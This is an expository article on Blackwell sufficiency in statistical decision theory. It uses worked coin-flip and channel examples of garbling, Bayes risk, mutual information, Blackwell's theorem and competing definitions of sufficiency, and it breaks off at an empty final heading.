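# Blackwell Sufficiency: When a Representation Loses No Decision Value

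## Decisions, experiments and statistics

In mathematical statistics and decision theory, a summary of data is Blackwell sufficient if nobody making a decision about the underlying unknown quantity could do better with the original data. The summary might be a risk score that a doctor reads instead of the full chart, or what the earlier layers of a neural network pass on to the last ones. The concept is named after the American mathematician David Blackwell, who around 1950 began to compare sources of data by the decisions they make possible. His work combined Ronald Fisher's sufficient statistic, introduced in the early 1920s as a summary that keeps everything a sample contains about an unknown quantity, with Abraham Wald's earlier recasting of statistics as the study of decisions under uncertainty.

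### The unknown and the data

The *state*, written θ, is the unknown fact on which the outcome of a decision depends. Suppose a drawer holds two coins that look alike. One lands heads with probability 1/4 and the other with probability 3/4. Someone takes a coin from the drawer and flips it three times. The state is that coin's probability of landing heads.

The *prior* is the probability of each state before any data come in. Here it is 1/2 for each coin.

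An *experiment* is a source of data, described by the probability of each observation in each state. It needs no laboratory: a thermometer, an eyewitness and a camera all count. When there are finitely many states and observations, the description is a table with a row for each state and a column for each observation, and every row adds up to 1. This is the table for a single flip:

| State | Heads | Tails |
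|---|---|---|
| θ = 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| θ = 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) defines an experiment in general form as a set of probability distributions over the possible observations, one for each state. Engineers call this a channel, and economists call it an information structure.

Three flips make an experiment with eight columns, one for each sequence. The sequence HHT has probability 3/4 × 3/4 × 1/4 = 9/64 if the coin favours heads, and 1/4 × 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/64 if it favours tails.

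The *posterior* is the probability distribution over states after the data are observed. Bayes' rule computes it by multiplying the prior probability of each state by the probability of the observation in that state, then dividing by the total so that the results add up to 1. With an even prior, the prior probabilities of 1/2 cancel, and after HHT the posterior for θ = 3/4 is 9/64 divided by 12/64, which is 3/4. The sequences HTH and THH lead to the same posterior because their probabilities are products of the same three factors. The eight sequences therefore fall into four groups by posterior, one for each number of heads.

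| Heads | Sequences | Probability if θ = 3/4 | Probability if θ = 1/4 | Overall frequency | Posterior for θ = 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | TTT | 1/64 | 27/64 | 7/32 | 1/28 |
| 1 | HTT, THT, TTH | 9/64 | 27/64 | 9/32 | 1/4 |
| 2 | HHT, HTH, THH | 27/64 | 9/64 | 9/32 | 3/4 |
| 3 | HHH | 27/64 | 1/64 | 7/32 | 27/28 |

The overall frequency is the average of the two probabilities to its left, since each coin is equally likely. For no heads, it is half of 1/64 plus half of 27/64, which is 28/128, or 7/32. The posterior probability of θ = 3/4 is the θ = 3/4 entry divided by the sum of both entries, so for no heads it is 1/(1 + 27) = 1/28. Three tails in a row are strong evidence for the tails-heavy coin, while a two-to-one split is much weaker evidence.

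The average of the four posteriors, weighted by their frequencies, is 1/2, the same as the prior. The average posterior equals the prior in every experiment, so although data can raise or lower a probability, its expected change before anyone sees the data is zero.

### Statistics and representations

A *statistic* is a function of the data. The number of heads is a statistic of the three flips, and so is the outcome of the first flip alone. When an agent or a network keeps the value of such a function in place of the data, the function is usually called a *representation*. In *Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning*, Sevetlidis (2026) splits a predictor into two steps: a representation maps the input to some internal value, and a "head" maps that value to an action. The head receives only the internal value, so it cannot use any distinction between inputs that the representation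 erases.

The count of heads discards the order of the flips. A coarser statistic, with only two values, records which side had the majority. A majority of heads has probability 27/64 + 27/64 = 27/32 if the coin favours heads, and 9/64 + 1/64 = 5/32 if it favours tails. These two probabilities add up to 1, so the posterior for θ = 3/4 is 27/32 after a majority of heads and, by symmetry, 5/32 after a majority of tails. Each majority occurs half the time.

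The posterior given a majority of heads is 27/32, about 0.84. It is the average of the posteriors for two heads (3/4) and three heads (27/28), weighted by how often each occurs among majorities of heads (9/16 and 7/16). Someone who knows only the majority holds an opinion that is correct on average, but cannot distinguish a case that calls for moderate confidence from one that calls for near certainty. The count of heads also merges sequences, but only those with the same posterior.

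Blackwell's 1951 paper reduces every experiment to a "standard" form, which replaces each raw observation with the posterior probabilities it would yield under an even prior. In standard form, the three flips have four possible outcomes: 1/28, 1/4, 3/4 and 27/28. A different apparatus that produced these four values with the same frequencies would be the same experiment for Blackwell's purposes.

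### Decisions and what they cost

A *decision problem* consists of a set of actions, a prior, and a *loss*, which is a number for each action in each state. Blackwell wrote an action as its list of losses, one per state, and nothing else about an action matters in this theory. If the task is to name the coin, a wrong answer might have a loss of 1 and a right answer a loss of 0. With the heads-heavy coin listed first, naming that coin is the action (0, 1) and naming the other is (1, 0). If the rules also let a player decline to answer at a loss of 1/5, that action is (1/5, 1/5). Economists tend to work with utility, which is loss with the sign reversed.

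A *decision rule* assigns an action to each observation, for example "name the heads-heavy coin if the first flip is heads". It may also choose at random among several actions, with probabilities that depend on the observation.

Any rule has an expected loss in each state, and the prior averages these into one number. The *Bayes risk* is the lowest such number that any rule can reach with the given data. Finding it is easier than a search through all rules would suggest. As van Rooyen (2025), in *On Experiments*, sets out, the best rule takes each observation separately, computes the posterior, and picks the action with the lowest expected loss under that posterior. The Bayes risk is then the average of those lowest losses over the observations:

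Bayes risk = Σₓ P(x) · minₐ Σ_θ P(θ | x) L(θ, a)

In the coin-naming problem, the lowest expected loss at any posterior is the probability of the less likely coin. For three flips, that gives 7/32 × 1/28 for no heads, 9/32 × 1/4 for one head, and the same two terms in reverse order for two and three heads. These sum to a Bayes risk of 20/128, or 5/32. The Bayes risk is 1/2 with no data, 1/4 with one flip, and still 1/4 with two. A second flip that agrees with the first only confirms the choice, and one that disagrees returns the posterior to 1/2, where either answer is equally good. The second flip therefore never improves the guess, even though it gives information about which coin it is.

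Assuming an even prior is not much of a restriction, because prior and loss enter the calculation only as a product. De Heide (2026), in *Statistical reduction before the target is known*, uses this to replace a change in the prior with a change in the loss. For example, an agent who gives the heads-heavy coin prior probability 0.9 and loses 1 for any error behaves exactly like an agent with an even prior who loses 1.8 for failing to name the heads-heavy coin and 0.2 for failing to name the other. So when every loss is considered, a single prior is enough, provided it gives every state positive probability.

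### Processing the data

A *garbling* is any processing of an observation, random or not, that makes no further use of the state. It can be written as a table with a row for each original observation and a column for each new one. Multiplying the original experiment's table by this one gives the table for the garbled experiment. QuantEcon's online economics lecture *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* gives a small example. An experiment has three signals, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in one state and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 in the other. The garbling leaves the outer two signals alone and replaces the middle one with either of them with equal probability. The new experiment has two signals, with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25 in the first state and 0.25 and 0.75 in the second, which is the same table as for one flip of the coin from the drawer.

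No further processing can undo this garbling. With an even prior, the first of the three original signals gives a posterior of 6/7, while the garbled experiment never gives one above 3/4. Further processing would be another garbling, which cannot raise the highest posterior.

Replacing three coin flips with the number of heads or the majority result is also a garbling, but a deterministic one. *Transitional Conditional Independence* (2021) likewise treats statistics as the deterministic case of the general theory.

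Garbling never lowers the Bayes risk. Someone who holds the raw data can garble it privately and then follow any decision rule that works from the garbled data, with the same results in every state. The best rule for the raw data is therefore at least as good as the best rule for the garbled data. Van Rooyen (2026), in *Beyond Blackwell*, points out that this argument requires only that processing cannot enlarge the set of strategies open to the decision-maker, where a strategy is a complete pattern of actions across states. The conclusion therefore still holds if some strategies are ruled out from the start, for instance because they treat two groups of people unequally.

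### Mutual information

Bayes risk depends on the loss. *Mutual information* measures how much an observation reveals about the state without reference to any particular stakes. Claude Shannon defined it, and Robert Fano later gave it its name, according to the textbook by Polyanskiy and Wu (2023), *Information Theory*. For a state θ and data X it is

I(θ; X) = Σ P(θ, x) log₂ [ P(θ, x) / (P(θ) P(x)) ]

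where the sum runs over all pairs of a state and an observation. The fraction compares how often the pair occurs with how often it would occur if the data had nothing to do with the state. The quantity is never negative, and it is zero exactly when state and data are independent.

The mutual information I(θ; X) is also a difference of two entropies. The entropy H(θ) of a distribution measures uncertainty in bits. It is the average of log₂(1/p) over the states, where p is the probability of each. Two equally likely coins have an entropy of 1 bit. The mutual information is I(θ; X) = H(θ) − H(θ | X), where H(θ | X) is the average entropy that remains after seeing the data. Particular data can still increase uncertainty. For example, someone who starts with probability 3/4 on the heads-heavy coin and then sees one tail ends up at 1/2, more uncertain than before.

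One flip of the coin gives about 0.19 bits of information about the state, two flips give 0.33 and three give 0.45. The second flip adds information even though it doesn't improve the chance of naming the coin correctly.

Mutual information is the amount by which the data lower the Bayes risk under *log loss*, as van Rooyen shows in *On Experiments*. In this decision problem, the action is to state a probability for each coin, and the loss is log₂(1/q), where q is the probability given to the coin that was drawn. The best action is to state the posterior, and the Bayes risk is then the remaining entropy H(θ | X). For the three flips, the risk drops from 1 bit to about 0.55.

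The *data-processing inequality* is the counterpart, for mutual information, of the fact that garbling never lowers the Bayes risk. In words, no processing of the data can increase the information they carry about the state. In symbols, if the state produces data X, and a garbling of X produces T, then

θ → X → T implies I(θ; T) ≤ I(θ; X)

The arrows mean that T depends on the state only through X. Without that condition, the inequality can fail. For example, a helper who saw which coin was taken from the drawer could write this on the record of the flips, adding information that the flips did not contain.

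Xie's *Lecture 4*, a set of course slides on information theory, derives the inequality by writing the information that X and T jointly carry about the state θ as two different sums. The first is I(θ; T) + I(θ; X | T), the information in T plus whatever X adds. The second is I(θ; X) + I(θ; T | X), where the last term is zero because T adds nothing once X is known. Hence I(θ; X) exceeds I(θ; T) by exactly I(θ; X | T), which cannot be negative. Processing loses nothing when this term is zero, meaning that the raw data X add nothing about the state once the processed version T is known.

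The count of heads meets that condition. Given two heads, the sequences HHT, HTH and THH each have probability 1/3 whichever coin was tossed, so the order of the tosses adds no information about the coin, and the count carries the same 0.45 bits as the full sequence. By Blackwell's theorem, the count therefore allows decisions as good as the full sequence does in every decision problem about the coin. The majority carries only about 0.37 bits, yet guessing the coin from it gives an error rate of 5/32, the same as guessing from the full sequence. This leaves the questions of which reductions never make decisions worse, and whether the answer shows what an agent must represent internally.

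## Blackwell's theorem: as good for every decision problem

Garbling an observation never improves a decision. Blackwell's theorem is the converse. If one experiment is at least as good as another in every decision problem, then the second is a garbling of the first.

### The theorem for two experiments

Take two experiments about the same state, both described by finite tables. In the version that Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017), in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order*, give, two conditions are equivalent:

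1. For every prior and every loss, the Bayes risk with the first experiment is no higher than with the second.
2. The second experiment is a garbling of the first.

The first condition covers infinitely many decision problems, but the second concerns only two tables. Linear programming can check whether some garbling turns the first table into the second.

Several people developed the result over a few years. Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman proposed ranking experiments by the losses they make attainable. In 1951, Blackwell proved that a garbling never ranks higher than the original experiment, for any number of states. He proved the converse only for two states and listed the general case as unsolved. Sherman and Stein then proved the converse in general for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a new proof that removed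 this restriction. Van Rooyen therefore calls the result the Blackwell–Sherman–Stein theorem.

The ranking doesn't depend on the agent having a prior. In his 1951 paper, Blackwell also considered a cautious agent who has none and picks the rule whose largest expected loss across states is smallest. One experiment is at least as good as another for such an agent, whatever the available actions, if and only if it is at least as good for every Bayesian.

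### The theorem for a statistic

A statistic is a garbling of the data, so it can never be better than the data. By the theorem, it is as good as the data in every decision problem exactly when the data are also a garbling of the statistic.

This is possible even though a statistic usually discards something, because a garbling only has to reproduce the probability of each observation in each state, not recover the observation that actually occurred. Someone who knows only that three flips gave two heads can pick HHT, HTH or THH at random, with probability 1/3 each. For any other count, they likewise pick at random among the sequences with that count. The invented sequence has the same distribution as a real one whether the coin favours heads or tails, so anyone who has to make a decision about the coin can use it in place of the real one and expect the same loss.

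De Heide states this case for finitely many states θ and observations x. Let P_θ(x) be the probability of observation x in state θ, let T be a statistic, and let Q_θ(s) be the probability that T takes the value s. Fix a prior π that gives every state positive probability. Three conditions are then equivalent:

1. The statistic T has the same Bayes risk as the data for every finite set of actions and every loss.
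2. A single table K(x | s), the same for every state, rebuilds the data from the statistic: P_θ(x) = Σₛ Q_θ(s) K(x | s).
3. T is sufficient in the classical sense, meaning that once its value is known, the data have the same distribution in every state.

### The coins with unequal costs

The majority result of three flips is as good as the full sequence for guessing which coin was flipped, since both give an error rate of 5/32. But no table K can rebuild the sequence from the majority. Three heads in a row give a posterior of 27/28 for the heads-heavy coin, while the majority never gives more than 27/32, and processing cannot raise the highest posterior. So the majority must be worse for some other loss.

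One such loss function weights the two kinds of error unequally. Suppose an agent must either declare that the coin's probability of heads is 3/4 or decline to do so. Wrongly declaring incurs a loss of 9, wrongly declining incurs a loss of 1, and the right choice incurs no loss. If p is the posterior probability that the coin is heads-heavy, declaring has an expected loss of 9(1 − p) and declining has an expected loss of p. Declaring is therefore better only when p is above 9/10.

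| Heads | Overall frequency | Posterior for θ = 3/4 | Expected loss of declaring | Expected loss of declining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7/32 | 1/28 | 243/28 | 1/28 |
| 1 | 9/32 | 1/4 | 27/4 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 9/32 | 3/4 | 9/4 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 7/32 | 27/28 | 9/28 | 27/28 |

An agent who knows the count declares after three heads and declines otherwise. The smaller losses in each row, weighted by frequency, are 1/128, 9/128, 27/128 and 9/128, which sum to a Bayes risk of 46/128, or 23/64. An agent who knows only the majority has a posterior of 27/32 or 5/32. Both are below 9/10, so this agent always declines, and the risk is 1/2. An agent who saw no flips would do equally well, so the majority is worthless for this decision, even though it is as good as the full data for another.

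### The proof

The easy half of the theorem assumes a table K that rebuilds the data from the statistic. An agent with only the statistic can draw a simulated observation from K and apply whatever rule it would have applied to the real data, with the same expected loss in every state. The statistic can never give a lower Bayes risk than the data, so the two Bayes risks are equal.

For the other half, suppose that no such table exists. De Heide's argument then constructs a loss on which the statistic does strictly worse.

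Each possible table K produces imitation data, in which observation x has probability Σₛ Q_θ(s) K(x | s) in state θ. Each imitation is a list of numbers, one for each pair of a state and an observation, so it is a point in a space with that many dimensions. Together these points form a convex set. For example, the point halfway between two imitations is also an imitation, because the agent can toss a fair coin to choose between the two tables. The set is also closed and bounded. The real data are another point in this space, which by assumption lies outside the set.

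A standard theorem of geometry says that a flat surface, or *hyperplane*, can separate a point from a closed, bounded convex set that does not contain it. In terms of numbers, there are weights h(θ, x), some perhaps negative, for which

Σ h(θ, x) P_θ(x) > Σ h(θ, x) Σₛ Q_θ(s) K(x | s) for every table K

where the outer sums run over all states and observations. The real data have a higher weighted total than any imitation.

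These weights become a decision problem if the agent's task is to name an observation. For naming observation a in state θ, the agent receives a payment of h(θ, a)/π(θ). The division cancels the prior when the agent averages over states. An agent with the real data can name what it saw, and its expected payment is the left side of the inequality. An agent with only the statistic must choose what to name from the value s, perhaps at random. Any way of doing this is itself a table K, so its expected payment is the right side, which is smaller. Subtracting the payments from a large constant C turns them into a non-negative loss:

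L(θ, a) = C − h(θ, a)/π(θ)

The statistic has a strictly higher Bayes risk than the data under this loss, which completes the argument.

The 9-to-1 loss is an instance of this construction. Give the sequence HHH a weight of 1 if the coin favours heads and −9 if it favours tails, and give every other sequence a weight of 0. For the real flips, the total is 27/64 − 9/64, or 9/32. An imitator who knows only the majority names HHH with some probability k after a majority of heads and some probability m after a majority of tails. The total is then

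k(27/32 − 9 × 5/32) + m(5/32 − 9 × 27/32) = −(18/32)k − (238/32)m

which is never above zero. The real flips lie on one side of the hyperplane and every imitation lies on the other. Naming HHH instead of another sequence gains 1 in one state and loses 9 in the other, exactly as declaring does compared with declining. The gap of 9/32 also matches the earlier calculation. The prior of 1/2 on each coin halves it to 9/64, the difference between a risk of 1/2 and a risk of 23/64.

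The proof has to get from condition 1, which allows the agent a different rule for every loss, to condition 2, which requires one table K that works for all of them. *Notes on Blackwell Dominance* (Börgers, 2023) makes this step explicit with a game between two players. One picks a garbling of the first experiment, and the other picks the losses on which to compare it with the second experiment. If the first player can always match the second experiment after seeing the losses, that player can also commit to one garbling in advance and match it on all losses, because the game has an equilibrium. The garbled table and the target table must then be identical. If any outcome were more likely in some state under the garbling, the opponent could make the garbling do worse by assigning a positive loss to that outcome in that state and zero to everything else.

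The last step is to show that the table K exists exactly when T is sufficient in the classical sense. If the data have the same distribution in every state once T is known, that distribution serves as K. For the other direction, de Heide uses *relative entropy*, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which no processing can increase. The proof compares the distribution of the data in one state with the average distribution over all states. Neither reducing the data to T nor rebuilding them with K can increase the distance between these two distributions. The rebuilt data have the original distance, so the distance for T must equal the distance for the full data. The distance for the full data is also the distance for T plus an average of the distances that remain once T is known. That average must therefore be zero, so the data have the same distribution in every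 state once T is known.

### Why one prior is enough

The proof uses a single prior π, but its result holds for every prior, as the theorem for two experiments requires. This is because the proof allows every loss, and changing the prior is equivalent to changing the loss. In de Heide's formula, an agent with prior ρ and loss L(θ, a) has the same expected loss as one with prior π and loss ρ(θ)L(θ, a)/π(θ).

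The formula divides by π(θ), so π must give every state positive probability. If an agent is certain that the coin favours heads, no sequence of flips can change its best action. A statistic that discards all the flips would then have the same Bayes risk as the data for every loss, but would be useless to an agent unsure which way the coin is biased.

Allowing every prior but fixing one loss is a much weaker requirement. An agent that only has to name the coin, with equal losses for the two errors, faces a different decision under each prior, but its loss always has the same two actions. With more than two states, naming the state correctly is only a small part of what an agent might have to decide.

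### When no compression is possible

The theorem also shows which observations a lossless statistic may merge. An observation's likelihood vector lists its probability in each state. For the sequence HHT, with the heads-heavy coin first, the vector is (9/64, 3/64). A sufficient statistic can give two observations the same value only if their likelihood vectors are proportional, meaning that one is a constant multiple of the other. Observations with proportional vectors lead to the same posterior under any prior. This implies De Heide's corollary: if no two possible observations have proportional likelihood vectors, a statistic that preserves the Bayes risk for every loss must give each observation a different value.

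This can happen with very little data. Suppose someone flips the coin once, and a witness who is right 60% of the time reports which coin it is. For the four combinations of flip and report, the probability if the coin favours heads divided by the probability if it favours tails is 9/2, 2, 1/2 and 2/9. These ratios all differ, so an agent that must be ready for every decision about the coin has to distinguish all four combinations.

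Enlarging the state can also rule out compression that was possible before. The count of heads is sufficient when one coin produces all three flips. Suppose that someone might have swapped a heads-heavy coin for a tails-heavy one after the first flip. With the swap, HHT has probability 3/4 × 1/4 × 3/4 = 9/64, while THH has probability 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/64. Without it, both sequences have probability 9/64. The likelihood vectors of HHT and THH are no longer proportional, so an agent that keeps only the count loses evidence about the swap.

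The corollary is strict because its premise requires exactly the same risk on every finite decision problem. As de Heide points out, coarser statistics may be enough when only some losses matter or when a small increase in risk, as measured by Le Cam's deficiency, is acceptable.

De Heide's second result concerns data that an agent has yet to collect. There are m separate streams of normally distributed readings, each with variance 1 and a mean of either +Δ or −Δ. The agent may sample the streams in any order and stop when it likes. After it stops, someone names a stream and asks for the sign of its mean. For each stream, the chance of a wrong answer must be at most α. The smallest expected number of readings, averaged over all combinations of signs, is exactly m times the number for a single stream. An agent with one real stream could simulate the other m − 1 and run any m-stream procedure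 on all of them, so that procedure must take at least as many readings from each stream, on average, as the best single-stream test. With Δ = 1/2 and α = 0.05, de Heide's lower bound is about 5.3 readings per stream.

The factor m depends on the streams being unrelated. If one reading carried information about several targets, preparing for all of them could take fewer resources. The guarantee also fails if the person asking chooses the stream based on the readings.

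### Many experiments are not comparable

Blackwell's relation is a *partial order*. For many pairs of experiments, neither is at least as good as the other in every decision problem. Three statistics of the same three flips show this: the count, the majority, and a statistic that records only whether all three flips were heads.

| Statistic | Mutual information with the coin | Error rate when naming the coin | Risk under the 9-to-1 loss |
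|---|---|---|---|
| Count of heads | 0.45 bits | 5/32 | 23/64 |
| Majority | 0.37 bits | 5/32 | 1/2 |
| All heads or not | 0.21 bits | 19/64 | 23/64 |

The count is at least as good as either of the others in every decision problem. The majority is better than "all heads or not" for naming the coin, but worse under the 9-to-1 loss, so neither is a garbling of the other. An agent that can store only one of these two needs some idea of which decision it will face to choose well between them.

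Blackwell's 1953 paper shows that when there are only two states, comparing two experiments on decisions between two actions is enough to compare them on every decision problem. This comparison needs only the rates of the two kinds of error, false alarms and misses. Börgers describes an equivalent test for two states that uses the posterior probability of one state, starting from an even prior. The test measures how far the posterior falls below a threshold t, counting zero when it doesn't, and averages this over the observations. One experiment is at least as good as another in every decision problem exactly when its average shortfall is at least as large for every t between 0 and 1. Better data push posteriors further towards 0 and 1 while their average stays at the prior.

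Narrowing the class of decision problems makes more pairs of experiments comparable. In a *monotone* decision problem, states and actions are ordered, and higher actions are more valuable in higher states, as when a doctor sets a dose according to the severity of an illness. For experiments in which higher signals are evidence for higher states, Erich Lehmann's 1988 order ranks one experiment above another when the first is at least as good in every monotone problem. *On the Monotonicity of Information Measures* (2024) explains that this order ranks every pair that Blackwell's order ranks, and some others.

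When two experiments aren't comparable, there may be no single weakest experiment that is at least as good as both for every decision problem. Bertschinger and Rauh (2014) show this in *The Blackwell relation defines no lattice*.

### More information, worse decisions

Mutual information gives each experiment a number, so it can rank any two. By the data-processing inequality, a garbling never has more mutual information than the original experiment. But when Blackwell's order doesn't rank two experiments, the one with more mutual information can be worse for a particular decision.

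A state is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and two noisy channels transmit it. The erasure channel delivers the correct value 70% of the time and a blank the other 30%. The flip channel always delivers a 0 or a 1, but the value is wrong 10% of the time.

The erasure channel carries 0.70 bits, because it removes all uncertainty in 70% of cases and none in the rest. The flip channel carries 0.53 bits, because 0.47 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty remains when one answer has probability 0.9. Yet an agent who has to guess the state does better with the flip channel, where 10% of guesses are wrong. With the erasure channel, the agent is always right when a value arrives and right half the time when a blank arrives, so 15% of guesses are wrong.

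The order reverses if the agent may decline to answer at a cost of 1/5, while a wrong answer costs 1.

| Measure | Erasure channel (30%) | Flip channel (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.70 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Expected loss when the agent must guess | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Expected loss when declining costs 1/5 | 0.06 | 0.10 |

With the erasure channel, the agent declines only when it receives a blank, for an expected loss of 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. With the flip channel, every observation leaves a 10% chance of error. Declining would give a higher expected loss than guessing, so the option to decline doesn't help. The erasure channel separates the cases in which the agent is certain from those in which it knows nothing, which is valuable only when the agent can act on the difference.

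The advantage in bits doesn't depend on the even prior. *A Quantitative Version of More Capable Channel Comparison* (Kougang-Yombi and Hązła, 2024) compares an erasure rate q with a flip rate p. If q is at most 4p(1 − p), the erasure channel carries at least as much information as the flip channel under every prior. It also carries at least as much about any earlier cause that affects the observation only through the state. Here 4p(1 − p) is 0.36, so an erasure rate of 0.30 meets the condition.

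To be at least as good in every decision problem, the erasure channel has to meet a stricter condition: its erasure rate q can be at most twice the flip rate p. This follows from a result reported in *Lower Bounds on Mutual Information for Linear Codes* (2024). The garbling replaces each blank with a random 0 or 1, which is wrong half the time, so an erasure rate of 20% becomes a flip rate of 10%, and an erasure rate of 30% becomes 15%. When the flip rate is 10%, an erasure channel with an erasure rate between 20% and 36% is more informative in bits under every prior but is not better for every decision.

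One of the equivalent conditions in QuantEcon's lecture explains the gap. It treats any concave function of the posterior as a measure of uncertainty. Concave means that the average of two posteriors is at least as uncertain as the two are on average. One experiment is at least as good as another in every decision problem exactly when, by every such measure, it leaves no more expected uncertainty than the other. Entropy and the probability of a wrong guess are both such measures, and the flip channel leaves less uncertainty by the second.

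If a statistic loses no bits about the state, as with the count of heads, and the prior gives every state positive probability, then relying on the statistic makes no decision worse. If it loses some bits, the number lost doesn't alone determine which decisions get worse. The majority loses fewer bits than "all heads or not", but it does worse under the 9-to-1 loss.

### Coarse-graining the state

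Rauh and colleagues also consider *pre-garbling*, which alters the state before the channel receives it and can raise expected utility. Suppose a channel always reports state 1 correctly but misreports state 0 in 10% of cases. Swapping the two states beforehand moves the errors to state 1. *Shannon's comparison of channels characterized by optimal decision making* (Lämmel and Shikhman, 2019) restates a version of this example in which a correct answer is worth 2 in state 0 and 1 in state 1. If both states are equally likely, the swap raises expected utility from 1.40 to 1.45, because the errors now occur in the state where a correct answer is worth less.

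The more surprising example in Rauh and colleagues' paper uses a pre-garbling that only discards detail. The state S is 0, 1 or 2. A coarse description f(S) merges states 0 and 1 and keeps state 2 separate. Two signals, X₁ and X₂, each take the value 0 or 1:

| State S | Prior | Probability that X₁ = 1 | Probability that X₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/8 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 1 | 3/8 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |

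The first signal, X₁, has the same distribution in states 0 and 1, so it depends on the state only through f(S). If all that matters is whether the state is 2, the two signals are equally good. States 0 and 1 are equally likely, so the average probability that X₂ = 1 across them is 1/3, the same as for X₁. Coarse-graining the input to X₂ produces X₁. When the state is 0 or 1, this means replacing it with a random choice between the two before generating X₂. X₁ carries roughly 0.31 bits of information about the full state, and X₂ carries roughly 0.66.

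An agent earns 1 for choosing action 0 in state 1 or action 1 in state 2, and nothing otherwise. With X₁, the best rule is to choose the action that matches the signal, which gives an expected utility of 3/8 × 2/3 + 1/4 = 1/2. With X₂, the same rule gives 3/8 × 1/3 + 1/4 = 3/8, and no other rule does better. The coarse-grained signal X₁ therefore supports better decisions in this problem, with less than half as much information as X₂. Rauh and colleagues call this paradoxical, since X₁ contains no information about S beyond what it contains about f(S), and X₂ is just as good a signal of f(S).

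The two comparisons cover different utilities, which resolves the paradox. The signals are equally good for decisions whose utility depends only on the action and f(S). Here the agent's utility also depends on S itself, because action 0 earns 1 in state 1 and nothing in state 0. Knowing f(S) would be enough to choose the best action, but an agent with a noisy signal also has to consider how much the choice matters in each state. It doesn't matter in state 0, where X₂ is most accurate. In state 1, X₂ has the value 0 only a third of the time, compared with two thirds for X₁.

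The example also doesn't contradict the rule that garbling never helps. Coarse-graining the input changes how the world generates the signal, and an agent who has already observed X₂ cannot redraw the state that produced it. Blackwell's theorem applies only once θ is fixed, and θ must include every distinction that affects the loss. A representation that is as good as the data for every decision about f(S) may still be worse for a decision about S.

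## Three definitions of sufficiency and where they come apart

Statisticians have defined sufficiency in three ways, based on the data, the posterior, or the decisions that a statistic allows. For coins, and for most models in practical use, the same statistics are sufficient under all three definitions. The definitions can give different results when the state has uncountably many possible values, and then it matters whether an agent has a prior.

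### Classical sufficiency

The MIT lecture notes *Sufficiency and Estimation* (2003) quote Fisher's 1922 idea that once a sufficient statistic is known, no other statistic from the same sample adds anything about the unknown quantity. The *classical* definition, familiar from Blackwell's theorem, makes this precise by requiring that the data, given the statistic T, have the same distribution in every state.

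Working out those conditional distributions can be tedious. In 1935 Jerzy Neyman gave a shortcut, the *factorization criterion*. T is sufficient exactly when the probability of the data splits into two factors:

P_θ(x) = G(θ, T(x)) · h(x)

The factor G may depend on the state but uses the data only through T, and the factor h is a function of the data alone.

A sequence of n coin flips with k heads has probability θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. This expression involves the data only through k, so it can serve as G, with h equal to 1. The count is therefore sufficient for any collection of coins, not only the two in the drawer. The factor h has more to do when the data are the numbers of calls x₁, …, xₙ that an office receives in n separate hours, at an unknown average rate λ. Under the standard Poisson model, their probability is

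e^(−nλ) λ^(x₁ + … + xₙ) · 1/(x₁! ⋯ xₙ!)

The total number of calls is sufficient. The last factor depends on how the calls were spread over the hours, which carries no evidence about the rate.

The criterion also proves that the majority is not sufficient. HHH and HHT have the same majority, so if the majority were sufficient, G would cancel from the ratio of their probabilities, and the ratio would be the same for every coin. The actual ratio is θ/(1 − θ), which is 3 for the heads-heavy coin and 1/3 for the tails-heavy one.

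### Posteriors and decisions

A statistic T is *Bayesian sufficient* if, for every prior, the posterior depends on the data only through T. Hajek, in *On Basic Concepts of Statistics*, credits Andrey Kolmogorov with a definition of this kind. For the coins in the drawer, each head multiplies the odds on the heads-heavy coin by 3 and each tail divides them by 3. After n flips with k heads, the odds are 3²ᵏ⁻ⁿ times the prior odds, whatever those were, so the count of heads is sufficient in this sense too.

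*Decision-theoretic sufficiency* concerns what an agent can achieve. The survey *Le cam theory on the comparison of statistical models* (2016) defines T as sufficient in this sense if, for every decision problem and every rule that uses the data, some rule that uses only T has the same expected loss in each state, without averaging over a prior. Suppose an agent names the heads-heavy coin whenever the first of three flips is heads. An agent who knows only the number of heads, k, can match this by naming the heads-heavy coin with probability k/3, the chance that the first flip was heads given k heads in total. Both agents have an error rate of 1/4, whichever coin it is.

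### Why the definitions usually agree

With finitely many states and observations, each definition implies the others. If the probabilities factorize, h(x) cancels from the numerator and denominator of Bayes' rule, so the posterior depends only on T. Conversely, suppose the posterior depends only on T for every prior. Take two observations with the same value of T, and a prior that gives two states probability 1/2 each. Since the posteriors are equal, the two observations have the same likelihood ratio between those states. This holds for every pair of states, so the observations' likelihood vectors are proportional and T is classically sufficient. Blackwell's theorem shows that both definitions are equivalent to the one based on decisions.

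The argument carries over to continuous data if the family of distributions is *dominated*, meaning that every state's distribution has a density with respect to a single measure. For example, all bell curves have densities with respect to ordinary length. *Sufficiency and Estimation* shows that any dominated family has a countable list of states whose distributions have a weighted average that gives probability zero only to events with probability zero in every state. A prior on that list can then replace a prior that gives every state positive probability. As a result, a statistic that is sufficient for each pair of states is sufficient for all of them together.

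Ramamoorthi (1982), in *Sufficiency and pairwise sufficiency in standard Borel spaces. II*, gives an example in which this step fails. A point lands in a unit square. For each θ between 0 and 1, there is a state θ in which the point lands at random on the vertical line at horizontal position θ. In one extra state, it lands at random on the diagonal. The family is not dominated, because there are uncountably many vertical lines and each has probability 1 in its own state. The statistic is the point's horizontal position.

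This statistic is sufficient for any two states. For example, to tell the line at 0.3 from the diagonal, we only need to check whether the position is exactly 0.3, which has probability zero on the diagonal. But when all the states are possible, a position of 0.3 could come from either the line at 0.3 or the diagonal, and we need the point's height to tell which.

A Bayesian whose prior gives the diagonal probability 1/2 and spreads the rest evenly over the lines would notice the loss, because the posterior depends on the height.

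### A test that only Bayesians can pass

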